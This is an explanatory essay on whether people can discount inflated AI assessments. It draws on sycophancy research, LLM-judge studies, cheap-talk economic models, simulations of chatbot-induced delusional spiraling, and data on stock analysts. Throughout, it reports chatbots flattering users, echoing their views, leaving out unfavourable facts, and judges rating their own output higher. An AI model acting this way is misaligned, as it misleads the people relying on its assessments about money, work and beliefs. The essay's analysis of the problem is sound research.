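# Can users reliably correct for inflated AI assessments?

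## What is an inflated AI assessment, and what does it take to correct one?

People use AI systems to judge business plans, student essays, grant applications, start-ups, and the answers of other AI systems. An assessment is inflated when it is too high for a systematic reason, so the AI would tend to rate similar cases too highly as well. A reader who expects this can adjust the assessment downward before acting on it. If readers do this reliably, inflated assessments do little harm. If they don't, they will put money and effort into things they would have avoided given an honest assessment.

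In an extreme case from April 2025, reported by VentureBeat, a user said on Reddit that ChatGPT had called a joke business idea, selling "shit on a stick", genius and had suggested investing $30,000 in it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, soon withdrew the update behind this behaviour. Its statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributed the problem to giving too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

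Few people would lose $30,000 on that idea, because it is obviously a joke. An inflated score is harder to correct in a more ordinary case, such as a sensible-looking plan for a café that deserves 5 out of 10 and gets 7.

In economists' terms, the evaluator, or sender, is the person, firm or AI system that issues the assessment, and the receiver is the person or institution that reads it and acts on it. Discounting, or decoding, means adjusting the assessment for the evaluator's expected bias before acting. If the chatbot habitually adds two points and the café owner subtracts two, she is a sophisticated receiver, meaning she expects the right amount of bias. If she subtracts only one, she is naive, and if she accepts the 7 without adjusting it, she is fully naive. "Naive" describes only her belief about the evaluator's bias, so a shrewd businesswoman can be naive about a chatbot she started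 using last week.

Averaging repeated AI scores cancels most of the random error but leaves the inflation unchanged. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 2,377 student essays several times each and found that repetition made a model's scores steadier but not more accurate. AI scores are not always inflated, however. In the same study, eleven of the twelve models scored the Brazilian essays lower than the human graders had, so a teacher who automatically subtracted points to correct for inflation would have made most of those scores less accurate.

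Calling an AI's score "too high" also requires a reference score to compare it with, and often there is no perfect one. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) compared AI scores with human ones on 2,267 British research grant applications, and the human reviewers' scores correlated with each other at only 0.24 on average. Experts scoring business ideas also disagree, so much that *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats their standards as differing from person to person. The average of several experts' scores is usually the best reference available. It supports a claim that an AI system scores too high across hundreds of cases much better than a claim that one café plan deserved a 5.

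A second yardstick is the AI system's own evidence. It is the natural one for sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with, validate or praise its user more than the facts warrant. A study in the journal *Science* found some degree of sycophancy in all 11 leading systems tested, according to Fortune (2026). *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) defines a sycophantic answer as one that is closer to the user's prior belief than the model's own best estimate is. Under this definition, sycophancy can deflate an assessment as well as inflate it, depending on whether the user underrates or overrates their own work. Suppose the model's evidence supports a score of 5 for the café plan, and the owner has revealed that she thinks it deserves an 8. An answer of 7 would be sycophantic. If she had thought it deserved a 3, a sycophantic answer might be 4,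 which is too low.

### What AI systems assess

The café owner is asking about her own work, so she is both the person receiving the assessment and the person being judged. Here inflation mostly takes the form of praise. A grading guide in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) describes the faults as overstating the originality or importance of what the user has done, offering strong encouragement where mild acknowledgement would fit, and replacing needed criticism with praise. She may also be hoping for good news, which would make it harder for her to discount the praise.

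When an AI assesses other people's work, the person receiving the assessment usually has a reason to want the truth, as a funder, teacher or investor does. The Spanish funder La Caixa already uses language models to pick out grant proposals that are unlikely to succeed, and people quickly review the results. Inflation can come from the material being assessed, because applicants describe themselves in glowing terms. *DealsFlow* (2026) describes a system for screening start-ups for venture capital investors, and its design assumes this problem. A language model reads and rates the founders' documents, and ordinary program code then combines the ratings, which it can lower but never raise.

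Developers also use large language models to grade AI output, because human graders are slow and expensive. A model in this role is called an LLM judge. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), models judged AI-written assessments of the risk that merchants pose to payment companies, and their scores averaged 0.46 points above the consensus of 26 industry experts. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges were more lenient than the human specialists. A developer who only wants to pick the best of several models can ignore inflation that is equal for all of them, because the ranking stays the same. Unequal inflation, however, can put the wrong model first. In the merchant study, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own work 1.14 points higher than the experts did, which is enough to cause such an error. The scores may also go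 to software, which corrects for inflation only if someone has programmed it to.

### Four forms of inflation

The simplest form of inflation is a constant upward shift. Suppose a chatbot rates plans from 1 to 10 and adds 2 to every true score, up to the maximum of 10. A user who knows this and sees a 7 can subtract 2 to recover the true score of 5. But plans with true scores of 8, 9 and 10 all get a 10, so even a user who knows the exact bias can't tell which of the three is the true score.

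This is called pooling, where different true qualities receive the same message, so no reader can tell them apart. If the three qualities are equally common, a reader's best guess is 9, which will be off by one point two times in three. An investor who wants only true 10s is even worse off, because two of every three plans with the top mark are below 10.

The example also shows why correcting a little may not help. Say the owner will open the café only if the plan is worth 6 or more. If she suspects some flattery and takes off one point, the 7 becomes a 6, and she still opens the café, as she would have with no correction.

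A compressed scale is harder to undo. Imagine a chatbot that starts every plan at 6 and adds 0.3 for each point of true quality on a 1-to-10 scale, so the worst plan gets 6.3 and the best gets 9. Across the ten true scores, the inflation averages about 2 points. Subtracting 2 from every score corrects the average, but the worst plan still gets about 4 and the best drops to about 7. The right correction is to subtract 6 and divide by 0.3. This recovers the true scores exactly if the chatbot reports decimals and makes no random errors, but dividing by 0.3 more than triples any random error. If the chatbot rounds to whole numbers, a reported 8 covers every true score from 5 to 8.

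Something close to this happened with the British grant applications. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers' average was between 4.1 and 4.4 in each of the four funding rounds, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of a little over 0.8. The best-performing model averaged between 4.6 and 4.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.3, though part of the narrow spread will come from averaging ten AI scores per application. Thelwall and colleagues rejected the scores as inaccurate and kept only the ranking, which still carried some information, since it correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.26. *GUIDE* (2025) found that language models also gave high, bunched scores to research ideas. Compression can also occur without any inflation on average. AI raters that avoid both ends of the scale score poor cases too high and excellent ones too low, a tendency that *Auditing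 Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines in clinical scoring.

Bias can also depend on who asks and how. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five AI assistants for comments on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, then asked again with a sentence added, such as "I wrote" or "I really like" the piece. Comments on the same text became more positive with these additions and more negative when the added sentence expressed dislike. Smaller cues also matter, and few users would guess that sounding unsure gets them more agreement. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices and found that ending the question with "maybe?" drew more agreement than ending it with "right?" in 103 of them, by 27 percentage points on average.

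Suppose the chatbot adds 3 points on the 10-point scale when the user says the plan is hers and 1 point when she does not. A reported 8 then corresponds to a true score of either 5 or 7. The owner could in principle work out which, since she knows what she typed, but a bank manager who sees only the forwarded score cannot.

In the last form, selective mention, the evaluator brings up the favourable facts and leaves out some of the others. This involves no false statement and often no number. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured it in conversations about 30 kinds of decision, from investing to charitable giving. Their chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the way the user was already leaning.

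To correct for this, a reader has to work out what it means when the AI raises no objection. Suppose half of all café plans have a serious flaw. A frank adviser mentions the flaw nine times in ten, so if he raises no objection, the chance of a flaw falls to about 9%. If a chatbot mentions it only four times in ten, the chance after no objection is still about 38%. A naive receiver who treats the chatbot's silence like the frank adviser's will be far too confident in the plan. A sophisticated receiver gets the odds right, but she still doesn't know what the flaw is, so she can't fix it.

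### What correction requires

The examples together give five conditions that have to hold before a receiver can undo the inflation in an assessment.

1. The receiver knows that there is a bias. This fails more easily than one might expect. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave 24 machine-learning novices two chatbots, one built to go along with their mistaken ideas and one that corrected them. Asked afterwards, 71% had noticed no difference.

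2. The receiver knows the size of the bias, which includes its direction. Experience with one system is a poor guide to another: Sunkavalli's twelve models agreed about equally well with human graders on which essays were better, yet the harshest and the most lenient lay 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. An exam board can measure the gap by having people score 30 to 100 essays for comparison. A person with one café plan has nothing to compare it with.

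3. The bias is stable from one case, one wording and one version of the system to the next. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced version 4.5 in the essay audit, scores for the same essays fell by 133 points. A teacher who had learned the right correction for the old version would have been wrong about every class graded by the new one.

4. The scale still separates the cases. Where three qualities of plan all receive a 10, no knowledge of the bias will bring the difference back.

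5. The receiver wants the correct answer and acts on it. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. There are also worldlier reasons to leave a flattering score alone. An owner who needs a bank loan may know perfectly well that her 7 is a 5 and still put the 7 in the application.

Warnings and experience can give a reader the knowledge that the first two conditions require. They cannot make a varying bias constant or help her distinguish between plans that all received the top mark, so even a perfectly informed and well-motivated reader may still be unable to correct an inflated assessment. Formal models of communication can address how much information a rational reader can recover when the evaluator can also account for her discounting.

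### Why stock analysts and credit raters are a useful comparison

Experiments on people reading flattering AI advice are recent, but finance has decades of data on the same problem, from two kinds of evaluator whose assessments have a known upward bias. Sell-side stock analysts study companies and advise investors to buy, hold or sell the shares. They work for investment firms, which pay them out of what the firm earns from its clients' trading and, often, from helping companies issue securities. An analyst is called affiliated if their employer has underwritten the rated company's securities, meaning it brought them to market. *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, points out that these firms also have a reason to be honest, because they want investor clients who stay satisfied for years. Even so, *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal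 and Chen, 2008) found that analysts made more favourable recommendations when they had larger conflicts of interest from their employer's banking and brokerage business. As late as November 2001, almost none of the analysts covering the energy company Enron were telling investors to sell, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enron and Stock Analyst Objectivity*. Enron filed for bankruptcy at the start of December.

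Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, using grades that run from AAA downwards. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* describes these grades as estimates of relative credit risk. Under the issuer-pays arrangement, the seller of a bond pays for its rating, but buyers rely on it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave AAA to many securities built from pooled loans, and they later cut many of them to below investment grade. The Congressional Research Service (2024) records that critics blame issuer-pays. Defenders reply that the agencies shared a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising. If the defenders are right, the error was honest, but buyers who took the AAA ratings at face value lost just as much money.

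These markets are informative because the evaluators issued the same kinds of message thousands of times, the outcomes became public, and readers had their own money at stake. Researchers can therefore see which readers discounted the messages. *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007), for instance, separates the trades of large investors, who allowed for the analysts' bias, from those of small investors, who took the recommendations literally.

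The comparison is imperfect, and most of the differences seem to make inflated AI assessments harder for readers to correct. An analyst gives every reader the same recommendation and, the SEC notes, generally has to disclose banking ties to the company being rated. A chatbot answers each user privately, in words that vary with the question. A subscriber who asks a chatbot about her own café plan pays the evaluator, as a bond issuer does, and also relies on its verdict, as a bond buyer does, so there is no separate buyer to question the verdict.

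## When can a receiver undo a bias in principle?

If an evaluator adds two points to every score, a reader who knows this can subtract two. An evaluator who cares how the reader reacts may then start adding four, and the reader will have to subtract four. Economists have studied where this process ends since the early 1980s. Their models assume that the reader reasons perfectly and usually that she knows exactly how large the bias is, so they give a rough upper limit on what discounting can achieve.

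### Costless talk conveys only categories

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the basic model in 1982, in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose a consultant assesses café plans for a bank. He sees each plan's true quality, a number between 0 and 1, and sends the bank a report. The bank then chooses a loan size, also between 0 and 1. The bank wants the loan to match the plan's quality, while the consultant wants it to be larger by a fixed amount b, his bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual loan and the one it wanted. Economists call the report cheap talk because it costs nothing to send and the bank can't verify it. Both sides know b, and all qualities are equally likely.

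Exact figures are useless here. If the bank believed the consultant's figures, he would add b to each. If it subtracted b, he would add 2b, and so on without end, because exaggerating carries no penalty. A vaguer report that only names a range, such as "poor" or "decent", can still be credible, provided the consultant never gains by naming the wrong range.

When b = 0.12, the most informative arrangement has two categories, "poor" for plans below 0.26 and "decent" for the rest. A bank lends the midpoint of the category it hears, which is 0.13 for "poor" and 0.63 for "decent". For a plan of quality 0.20, the consultant would like a loan of 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so he calls the plan poor despite his bias. For a plan of exactly 0.26, he would like 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both loans, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. Above that point he prefers "decent".

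The same reasoning determines the width of every category. At each border, the consultant must be indifferent between the loans for the two adjacent categories, and he wants a loan b above the border. If the lower category has width L and the upper one has width L′, the two loans lie L/2 below the border and L′/2 above it. They are equally far from his target only if L′ = L + 4b, so each category is wider than the one below it by four times the bias.

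*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists the exact categories for several values of the bias b. With b = 0.04 there are four categories, with borders at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. The top category is the widest and holds nearly half of all plans. With b = 0.12 it holds 74%. Once b reaches 0.25, only one category is possible, so the bank learns nothing from the report.

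In this model, the bank's estimates are right on average but imprecise. When it hears "decent", it bases the loan on the average quality of decent plans, so it overestimates some and underestimates others. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would be 0 with exact information and 0.29 with none. It is 0.11 when b is 0.04 and 0.19 when b is 0.12. The consultant is also worse off. When b is 0.12, his average loss is more than three times what it would be if he could commit to reporting truthfully. He can't, because if the bank believed his figures, he would have a reason to exaggerate them.

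These categories are the best case. Reports can also be coarser, or even so uninformative that the bank is right to ignore them. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

The result depends on an evaluator who adapts to how the reader will interpret him, and language models may not do this. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the consultant's role, told them the bias and the payoffs, and collected nearly 40,000 messages. By default, the models mostly reported the true value plus their bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A reader who knows that the models do this can subtract the bias and recover the true value. At a bias of 0.12, the messages scored about 0.82 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (complete information), while the best equilibrium would score 0.18.

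This is encouraging for users, but the reader in the study was a statistical program that had learned each model's habits from messages with the true values attached, which a café owner never has. The models also had nothing to gain from being vague with such a program. Four newer models could often name the correct categories when the prompt gave the number of categories, so they might have been vaguer if that had helped them.

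Training could also make a chatbot adapt to users' discounting, which it doesn't do within a single conversation. If users learned to read a 7 as a 5 and then gave the chatbot poor ratings for discouraging them, a developer who trained the next version on those ratings would push it towards giving an 8 or a 9 instead.

### Inflated language and naive readers

Crawford and Sobel's model doesn't explain why assessments are too high when read literally. The consultant could call his categories "good" and "excellent" or "red" and "blue", and the bank would lend the same amounts either way. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, get inflated assessments by adding naive readers.

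In the simplest example, the evaluator addresses a whole market and cares only about its average response. A share α of readers is fully naive and the rest are sophisticated. The scale has no upper limit, as in a share price forecast. In equilibrium, the evaluator reports the true value plus b/α.

Suppose an evaluator has a bias of 1, meaning he wants the average response to be 1 above the true value. The true value is 5, half the readers are naive, and he reports 7. Sophisticated readers subtract 2 and arrive at 5, naive readers believe 7, and the average response is 6, as he wanted. If he reported 8, sophisticated readers would infer 6, naive readers would believe 8, and the average would be 7, which is more than he wants. The naive readers therefore stop the escalation that makes exact figures useless in Crawford and Sobel's model.

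Sophisticated readers now recover the true value, while naive readers overestimate it by b/α. The fewer naive readers there are, the further the evaluator has to mislead each of them to move the average estimate by the same amount. If only one reader in ten is naive, the evaluator reports 15 for a true value of 5.

Naive readers also change the evaluator's incentives. In Crawford and Sobel's model, his bias hurts him, so he would want to remove it, for example by separating research from sales. But when some readers are naive, he always gets the average response he wants. Kartik and colleagues suggest that this could justify requiring financial firms to separate their analysts from their investment bankers, since the firms might not do so voluntarily.

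The same formula holds for a single reader if the evaluator doesn't know whether she is naive and the scale is unlimited in both directions. This is closer to a chatbot answering one user. Inflation can also arise without any naive readers if exaggerating has a downside for the evaluator, such as a risk of punishment or a bad conscience. He then exaggerates until going further would hurt him more than it helps. All readers correct for this, but he can't stop on his own, because if they expect two extra points, they will take an honest 5 for a 3.

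To recover the truth fully, a sophisticated reader has to know both the bias and the share of naive readers, and the share is hard to observe. If she thinks half the market is naive when the true share is a quarter, she subtracts 2 points from a message that contains 4 points of inflation. Her correction is in the right direction, but her estimate is still 2 points too high. The equilibrium is also only one of several possible ones, and it requires a scale with no upper limit.

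### When the scale has a top

Most AI scores have a maximum. In *Naive audience and communication bias*, Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) model an evaluator who can't report anything above the top of the scale and a reader who may be naive. The evaluator adds b/α to low and middling scores, as before. Near the top he can't add that much, so he gives a range of good cases nearly the same, maximal report.

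Their formulas give the following results for a bias of 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10. The last row comes from Crawford and Sobel's model, in which nobody is naive.

| Chance that the reader is naive | Points added below the top range | True scores that a sophisticated reader could recover exactly | True scores that she could not tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 to 7.6 | 7.6 to 10 |
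| 25% | 4 | 0 to 6 | 6 to 10 |
| 0% | no fixed number | none | 0 to 3, and 3 to 10 |

As readers become more sophisticated, the evaluator's reports carry less information. If all readers are naive, each reader's estimate is too high by at most 1 point, whereas if all are sophisticated, their estimates are right on average but typically off by about 1.8 points. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that warning naive readers about biased advice may reduce the information everyone receives, while reducing the bias increases it. Still, for any given mix of readers, the sophisticated ones do better than the naive ones.

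This perverse effect occurs only if the evaluator responds when readers change how they interpret his assessments. A chatbot that always adds 2 points, whatever its users believe, would remain just as informative after they learned to subtract 2. The effect could matter over several versions of a chatbot if each version were trained on the reactions of increasingly suspicious users.

The calculation also assumes that the bias is small compared with the scale and that all true scores are equally likely. When naive readers are rare, Crawford and Sobel's categories can also persist, but only if sophisticated readers make the odd inference that an unexpectedly low report is a sign of high quality.

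Laboratory results broadly fit the theory. Ottaviani and Squintani cite an experiment by Cai and Wang in which people played a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. When the bias was large, senders chose the highest message 57% of the time, and high messages were less informative than low ones. Senders also revealed more than is theoretically possible when all players are fully rational, as one would expect if some receivers are naive.

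*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) shows that a receiver can't fully undo inflation at the top of a scale, even when nobody is naive. In its model, the evaluator incurs a lying cost that grows faster the further he strays from the truth. To show that a plan is better than the next one down, he has to give it a higher, more inflated score, until he reaches the maximum. All plans above that point get the maximum score, so the receiver can't tell them apart by their scores. Kartik proves that this happens however large the lying cost is, as long as better plans never get lower scores than worse ones.

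The pool of plans that get a 10 shrinks when the evaluator minds exaggeration more. Suppose again that the bias is 1 point on a ten-point scale. If he minds a point of exaggeration as much as he minds the reader's response being a point away from what he wants, then by Kartik's formulas he adds at most 1 point, and every plan with a true score above about 8.6 gets a 10. If he minds exaggeration only a quarter as much, he adds up to about 3.7 points, and every plan above about 6.2 gets a 10. These figures are for the equilibrium with a single group at the top.

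A pool at the top mainly hurts readers who are looking for the best plans. A funder who only wants to screen out weak plans can do so, because the true assessment can still be inferred from a low score.

### Advice slanted towards the user's own view

In the models so far, the evaluator pushes every reader in the same direction, but a sycophantic chatbot encourages optimists and agrees with pessimists. Conlon and Schwardmann include a short model of this alongside their experiment.

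Two users want to estimate the same unknown quantity. One starts with a high guess and the other with a low one. The AI has its own evidence, s, which is right on average but noisy, and it sends each user the message

m = s + βd,

where d is +1 for the user who leans up and −1 for the user who leans down. The number β is the strength of the sycophancy. The formula follows from assuming that the AI gains from leaning the user's way and loses from departing from its evidence. What the user does with the message doesn't enter into it. The AI therefore has no reason to add more slant when she discounts, and the escalation in Crawford and Sobel's model never starts.

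Users don't know β exactly, but a rational user knows its average and how much it varies. She removes the slant she expects and then takes a weighted average of the result and her initial guess:

new estimate = (1 − w) × initial guess + w × (m − expected β × d).

The weight w is the variance of her prior (her initial uncertainty) divided by the sum of three variances, those of the prior, of the noise in the AI's evidence and of β. From this follows the change in divergence, which is the gap between the two users' estimates:

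change in gap = w × [2(β − expected β) − initial gap].

Suppose two partners ask a chatbot about their planned café's first-year profit, in tens of thousands of dollars. One expects a profit of 1 and the other a loss of 1, so the gap is 2. Let the prior variance be 1 and the other two variances 0.5 each, which makes w = 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Suppose the chatbot's evidence points to breaking even, so s = 0. Any other value of s would shift both partners equally and leave the gap the same.

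If β is 1, the optimist hears 1 and the pessimist hears −1. Sophisticated partners, who expect a β of 1, both infer that the evidence supports 0. They each move halfway there, to 0.5 and −0.5, so the gap between them falls from 2 to 1. Partners who expect no bias take what they hear at face value. It matches their own guesses, so they don't move and the gap stays at 2.

Now let β be 0.5. The optimist hears 0.5 and the pessimist −0.5. Even if neither discounts anything, they move halfway towards these figures, to 0.75 and −0.75, and the gap falls to 1.5. The gap narrows whenever 2β is smaller than the initial gap, because the slanted messages are then closer together than the users were. So Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that sycophantic advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together doesn't by itself show that those people discounted the flattery.

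Secretly making the chatbot more sycophantic also would not distinguish users who expected the original amount of bias from users who expected none. In this example, raising β by 0.5 widens the gap by 0.5 for both groups. Because the groups differ only in how much bias they expect, a researcher has to find out that amount or calculate it from the size of the gap, which requires knowing how much weight they give the advice.

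Uncertainty about β makes the advice less useful even when users are right about β's average. If the partners knew β exactly, its variance would be 0, w would rise to 2/3, and the advice would reduce the variance of each partner's uncertainty from 1 to 1/3. When β has a variance of 0.5, the advice reduces that uncertainty only to 1/2, so the partners lose a quarter of the benefit. The more β varies between chatbots or conversations, the less weight a rational user can give the advice, and in the extreme she should ignore it.

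The standard deviation of β in the example is about 0.7. An optimist who expects a β of 1 but uses a chatbot whose β is 1.7 will end up 0.35 too high because of the slant she missed. Another optimist, whose chatbot has a β of 0.3, will end up 0.35 too low. Their errors cancel in the average, but neither user's own error gets smaller.

The model relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that users already know the distribution of β and that the slant is the same whether the café plan is good or terrible, which rules out compressed scales, where weak plans gain the most. It also assumes that each user gets only one message, so users can't learn about the chatbot over time or be drawn in by it.

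### Long conversations with an agreeable chatbot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate users who learn as they go, to explain cases in which people became certain of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. An "ideal Bayesian" updates her beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require.

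The simulated user considers a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% sure of each answer. In each round she voices an opinion picked at random in proportion to her current belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot privately looks at two new pieces of evidence, each pointing to the truth with probability 3/5, and tells her about one of them. In an impartial round it picks one at random and reports it correctly. In a sycophantic round it makes whichever claim most supports the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not the claim is true. She then updates her belief before the next round.

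Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic rounds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user at any point became at least 99% sure of the false answer. The simulated user's only source of information is the chatbot, whereas real people can ask a doctor or look something up. The rates are therefore useful for comparing different chatbots and different users, but not for forecasting how often real people would spiral.

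The naive user believes that every round is impartial, so each claim changes her odds by a factor of 1.5. If she hears 12 more claims for the false answer than for the true one, her confidence in the false answer rises from 50% to over 99%. With a fully impartial chatbot, this happens by chance in fewer than 1% of conversations. The rate was significantly higher when only one round in ten was sycophantic, and it kept rising with the level of sycophancy, reaching one half when every reply echoed the user. In that case she becomes certain of an answer, and whether it is true depends on which opinion she happened to voice early on.

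In these simulations, the user's opinion shapes the chatbot's reply, the reply strengthens her belief, and she becomes more likely to voice the same opinion again. This loop misleads her even though the chatbot isn't designed to convince her of anything in particular. To check this, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made random claims instead of agreeable ones. It misled naive users too, but less often at every level above zero.

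They then limited the chatbot to true facts, so it could choose between its two pieces of evidence but not invent any. Spirals became less common, but they still increased with sycophancy, and one sycophantic round in ten was again enough for a significant rise. This is because a randomly chosen fact supports the false answer 40% of the time, but at least one of the two facts does so 64% of the time. When the user voices the false opinion, a sycophantic chatbot can therefore support it with a true fact in 64% of rounds, and the naive user treats these facts as a fair sample.

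The third simulation gave the user the knowledge that a good warning might provide. She knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and exactly how it chooses its replies when it is, but not how often this happens. She starts out considering every frequency from 0 to 1 equally likely, then estimates the frequency and the answer to her question together. Spirals were much rarer than among naive users, but still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of rounds were sycophantic. From 60% upwards, the rate of spirals declined because constant agreement is easy to notice.

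An ideal reasoner who knows the chatbot's method can still be misled because she has to judge both the chatbot and the question from the same replies. If it keeps agreeing with her, it may be flattering her, or she may be right and the evidence may support her. In most conversations, she can eventually tell which from the pattern of replies. In a few, the evidence happens to favour the false answer while she is voicing it, and she concludes that the chatbot is fairly honest and that she is right. Distrusting everything isn't a solution, since a chatbot that is sycophantic in three rounds out of ten is informative in the other seven, and she would lose that information.

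Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by choosing which investigations to carry out, even though the judge knows exactly what he is doing. The judge's beliefs are correct on average, but the prosecutor influences which cases cross the threshold for conviction.

The effect on informed users is small in absolute terms, because someone who reasons correctly from correct starting assumptions can't often be 99% sure of something false. Averaged over all the levels of sycophancy the user considered possible, the rate of spirals can't exceed about 1%. Chandra and colleagues answer that small rates matter when a billion people use chatbots. Informed users also lose out when sycophancy is high, since they are rarely deluded but learn almost nothing. They recognise that the replies are worthless and stay near 50%, much like the bank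 when the consultant's bias is too large.

Real users may do worse than the simulated user after they become suspicious. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose chat transcripts show that they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

The last simulation combined the two remedies by pairing an informed user with a chatbot limited to true facts. The informed user did better than a naive one at every level of sycophancy. But spirals still became more common as sycophancy increased, and the increase was significant once the chatbot was sycophantic in at least 20% of rounds. The truthful chatbot also misled informed users more effectively than one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected true facts leave fewer statistical traces than invented ones, which makes it harder for the user to work out how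 much to discount.

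## Do investors discount optimistic stock analysts?

Stock analysts' ratings provide a real-world test of these models. In the 1990s, American analysts rated shares on a five-step scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell" and rarely used the two lowest steps. Malmendier and Shanthikumar counted 121,130 recommendations for companies on the New York Stock Exchange between October 1993 and December 2002. The last row below covers brokerages that underwrote no securities in those years.

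| Analysts | Strong buy | Buy | Hold | Sell | Strong sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25.7% | 32.9% | 36.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Unaffiliated | 25.2% | 32.3% | 37.8% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Affiliated | 32.4% | 39.6% | 25.7% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| At brokerages that never underwrote | 27.2% | 28.0% | 36.6% | 4.3% | 3.9% |

Analysts had reasons to be generous even without an underwriting deal. A "buy" can bring in business from any investor, whereas a "sell" mostly interests people who already own the shares. Company managers also complained about low ratings and sometimes froze out the analysts who gave them. Underwriting added to the pressure. 72% of affiliated recommendations were positive, against 57% of unaffiliated ones. The gap was nearly as wide among companies that had all recently issued shares or bonds, which suggests it didn't arise mainly because companies that have just raised money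 are better investments. In the 665 cases where the analyst's bank went on to underwrite a share issue for the company within two years, 85% of the ratings were positive and only two were a "sell".

Later share prices are better evidence of inflation than a lopsided distribution of ratings, which can arise because analysts choose to cover companies they like. Malmendier and Shanthikumar calculated what an investor would have earned by acting on every rating, buying on "buy" and "strong buy" and betting against the shares on "sell" and "strong sell". Over the following year, an investor who acted on unaffiliated analysts' ratings would have earned 4.5 percentage points less than the shares' past behaviour predicted, while one who acted on affiliated analysts' ratings would have earned 17.8 points less.

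That second figure compares returns with a prediction, so it isn't the amount of money investors lost. The prediction extrapolates from each share's performance over an earlier year, which makes it high for shares that had recently risen sharply. In plain returns, among companies that had recently issued shares, followers of affiliated analysts gained 11.5% in the year and followers of unaffiliated analysts gained 13.8%. An investor who bought every new issue without reading any analyst gained 15.8%.

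A crude correction for the bias removed much of the shortfall, including for affiliated analysts. Someone who bought only on "strong buy" and bet against everything rated lower still fell short of the yardstick by 2.5 points with unaffiliated analysts and 3.9 with affiliated ones.

### How large and small traders read the same rating

To see who made such a correction, Malmendier and Shanthikumar used the exchange's record of each trade. The record doesn't identify the traders, so they inferred the type of investor from the trade's size. They attributed trades of up to $20,000 to individuals and trades above $50,000 to institutions such as pension funds, and excluded those in between.

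Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so a count of trades doesn't reveal which side was keener. The researchers therefore looked at the price. If it was close to what sellers were asking, the buyer had probably wanted the shares at once, and the trade counted as buyer-initiated. If it was close to what buyers were offering, it counted as seller-initiated. For each share, day and group of traders, they computed

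imbalance = (buyer-initiated trades − seller-initiated trades) / (buyer-initiated trades + seller-initiated trades).

They then subtracted the average imbalance for that share and year and divided by its standard deviation. This abnormal buying pressure is positive when a group is keener to buy than usual. The table gives the total for the day of the recommendation and the next trading day, based on 86,962 recommendations from February 1994 to July 2001. The affiliated figures add the estimated difference for affiliated analysts to the basic reaction.

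| What the analyst says | What large traders do | What small traders do | Large traders, if the analyst is affiliated | Small traders, if the analyst is affiliated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | buy (+0.11) | buy (+0.24) | nothing clear (−0.02) | buy (+0.22) |
| Buy | nothing clear (+0.01) | buy (+0.13) | nothing clear (−0.06) | buy (+0.15) |
| Hold | sell (−0.09) | nothing clear (+0.01) | sell (−0.09) | nothing clear (+0.01) |
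| Sell | sell (−0.12) | sell (−0.14) | too few cases | too few cases |
| Strong sell | sell (−0.10) | sell (−0.11) | too few cases | too few cases |

Large traders behaved as if each of the top three ratings were one step lower. When the analyst was affiliated, they discounted the rating by another step, so even a "strong buy" did not lead them to buy. Small traders followed the ratings literally, whether or not the analyst was affiliated.

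These average effects are small, and the data are very noisy. The two-day figure for small traders typically varied by about 1.6 from one recommendation to the next, so a reaction of 0.24 is easy to detect across thousands of cases but not in a single one. The ratings explained less than 1% of the variation in either group's trading.

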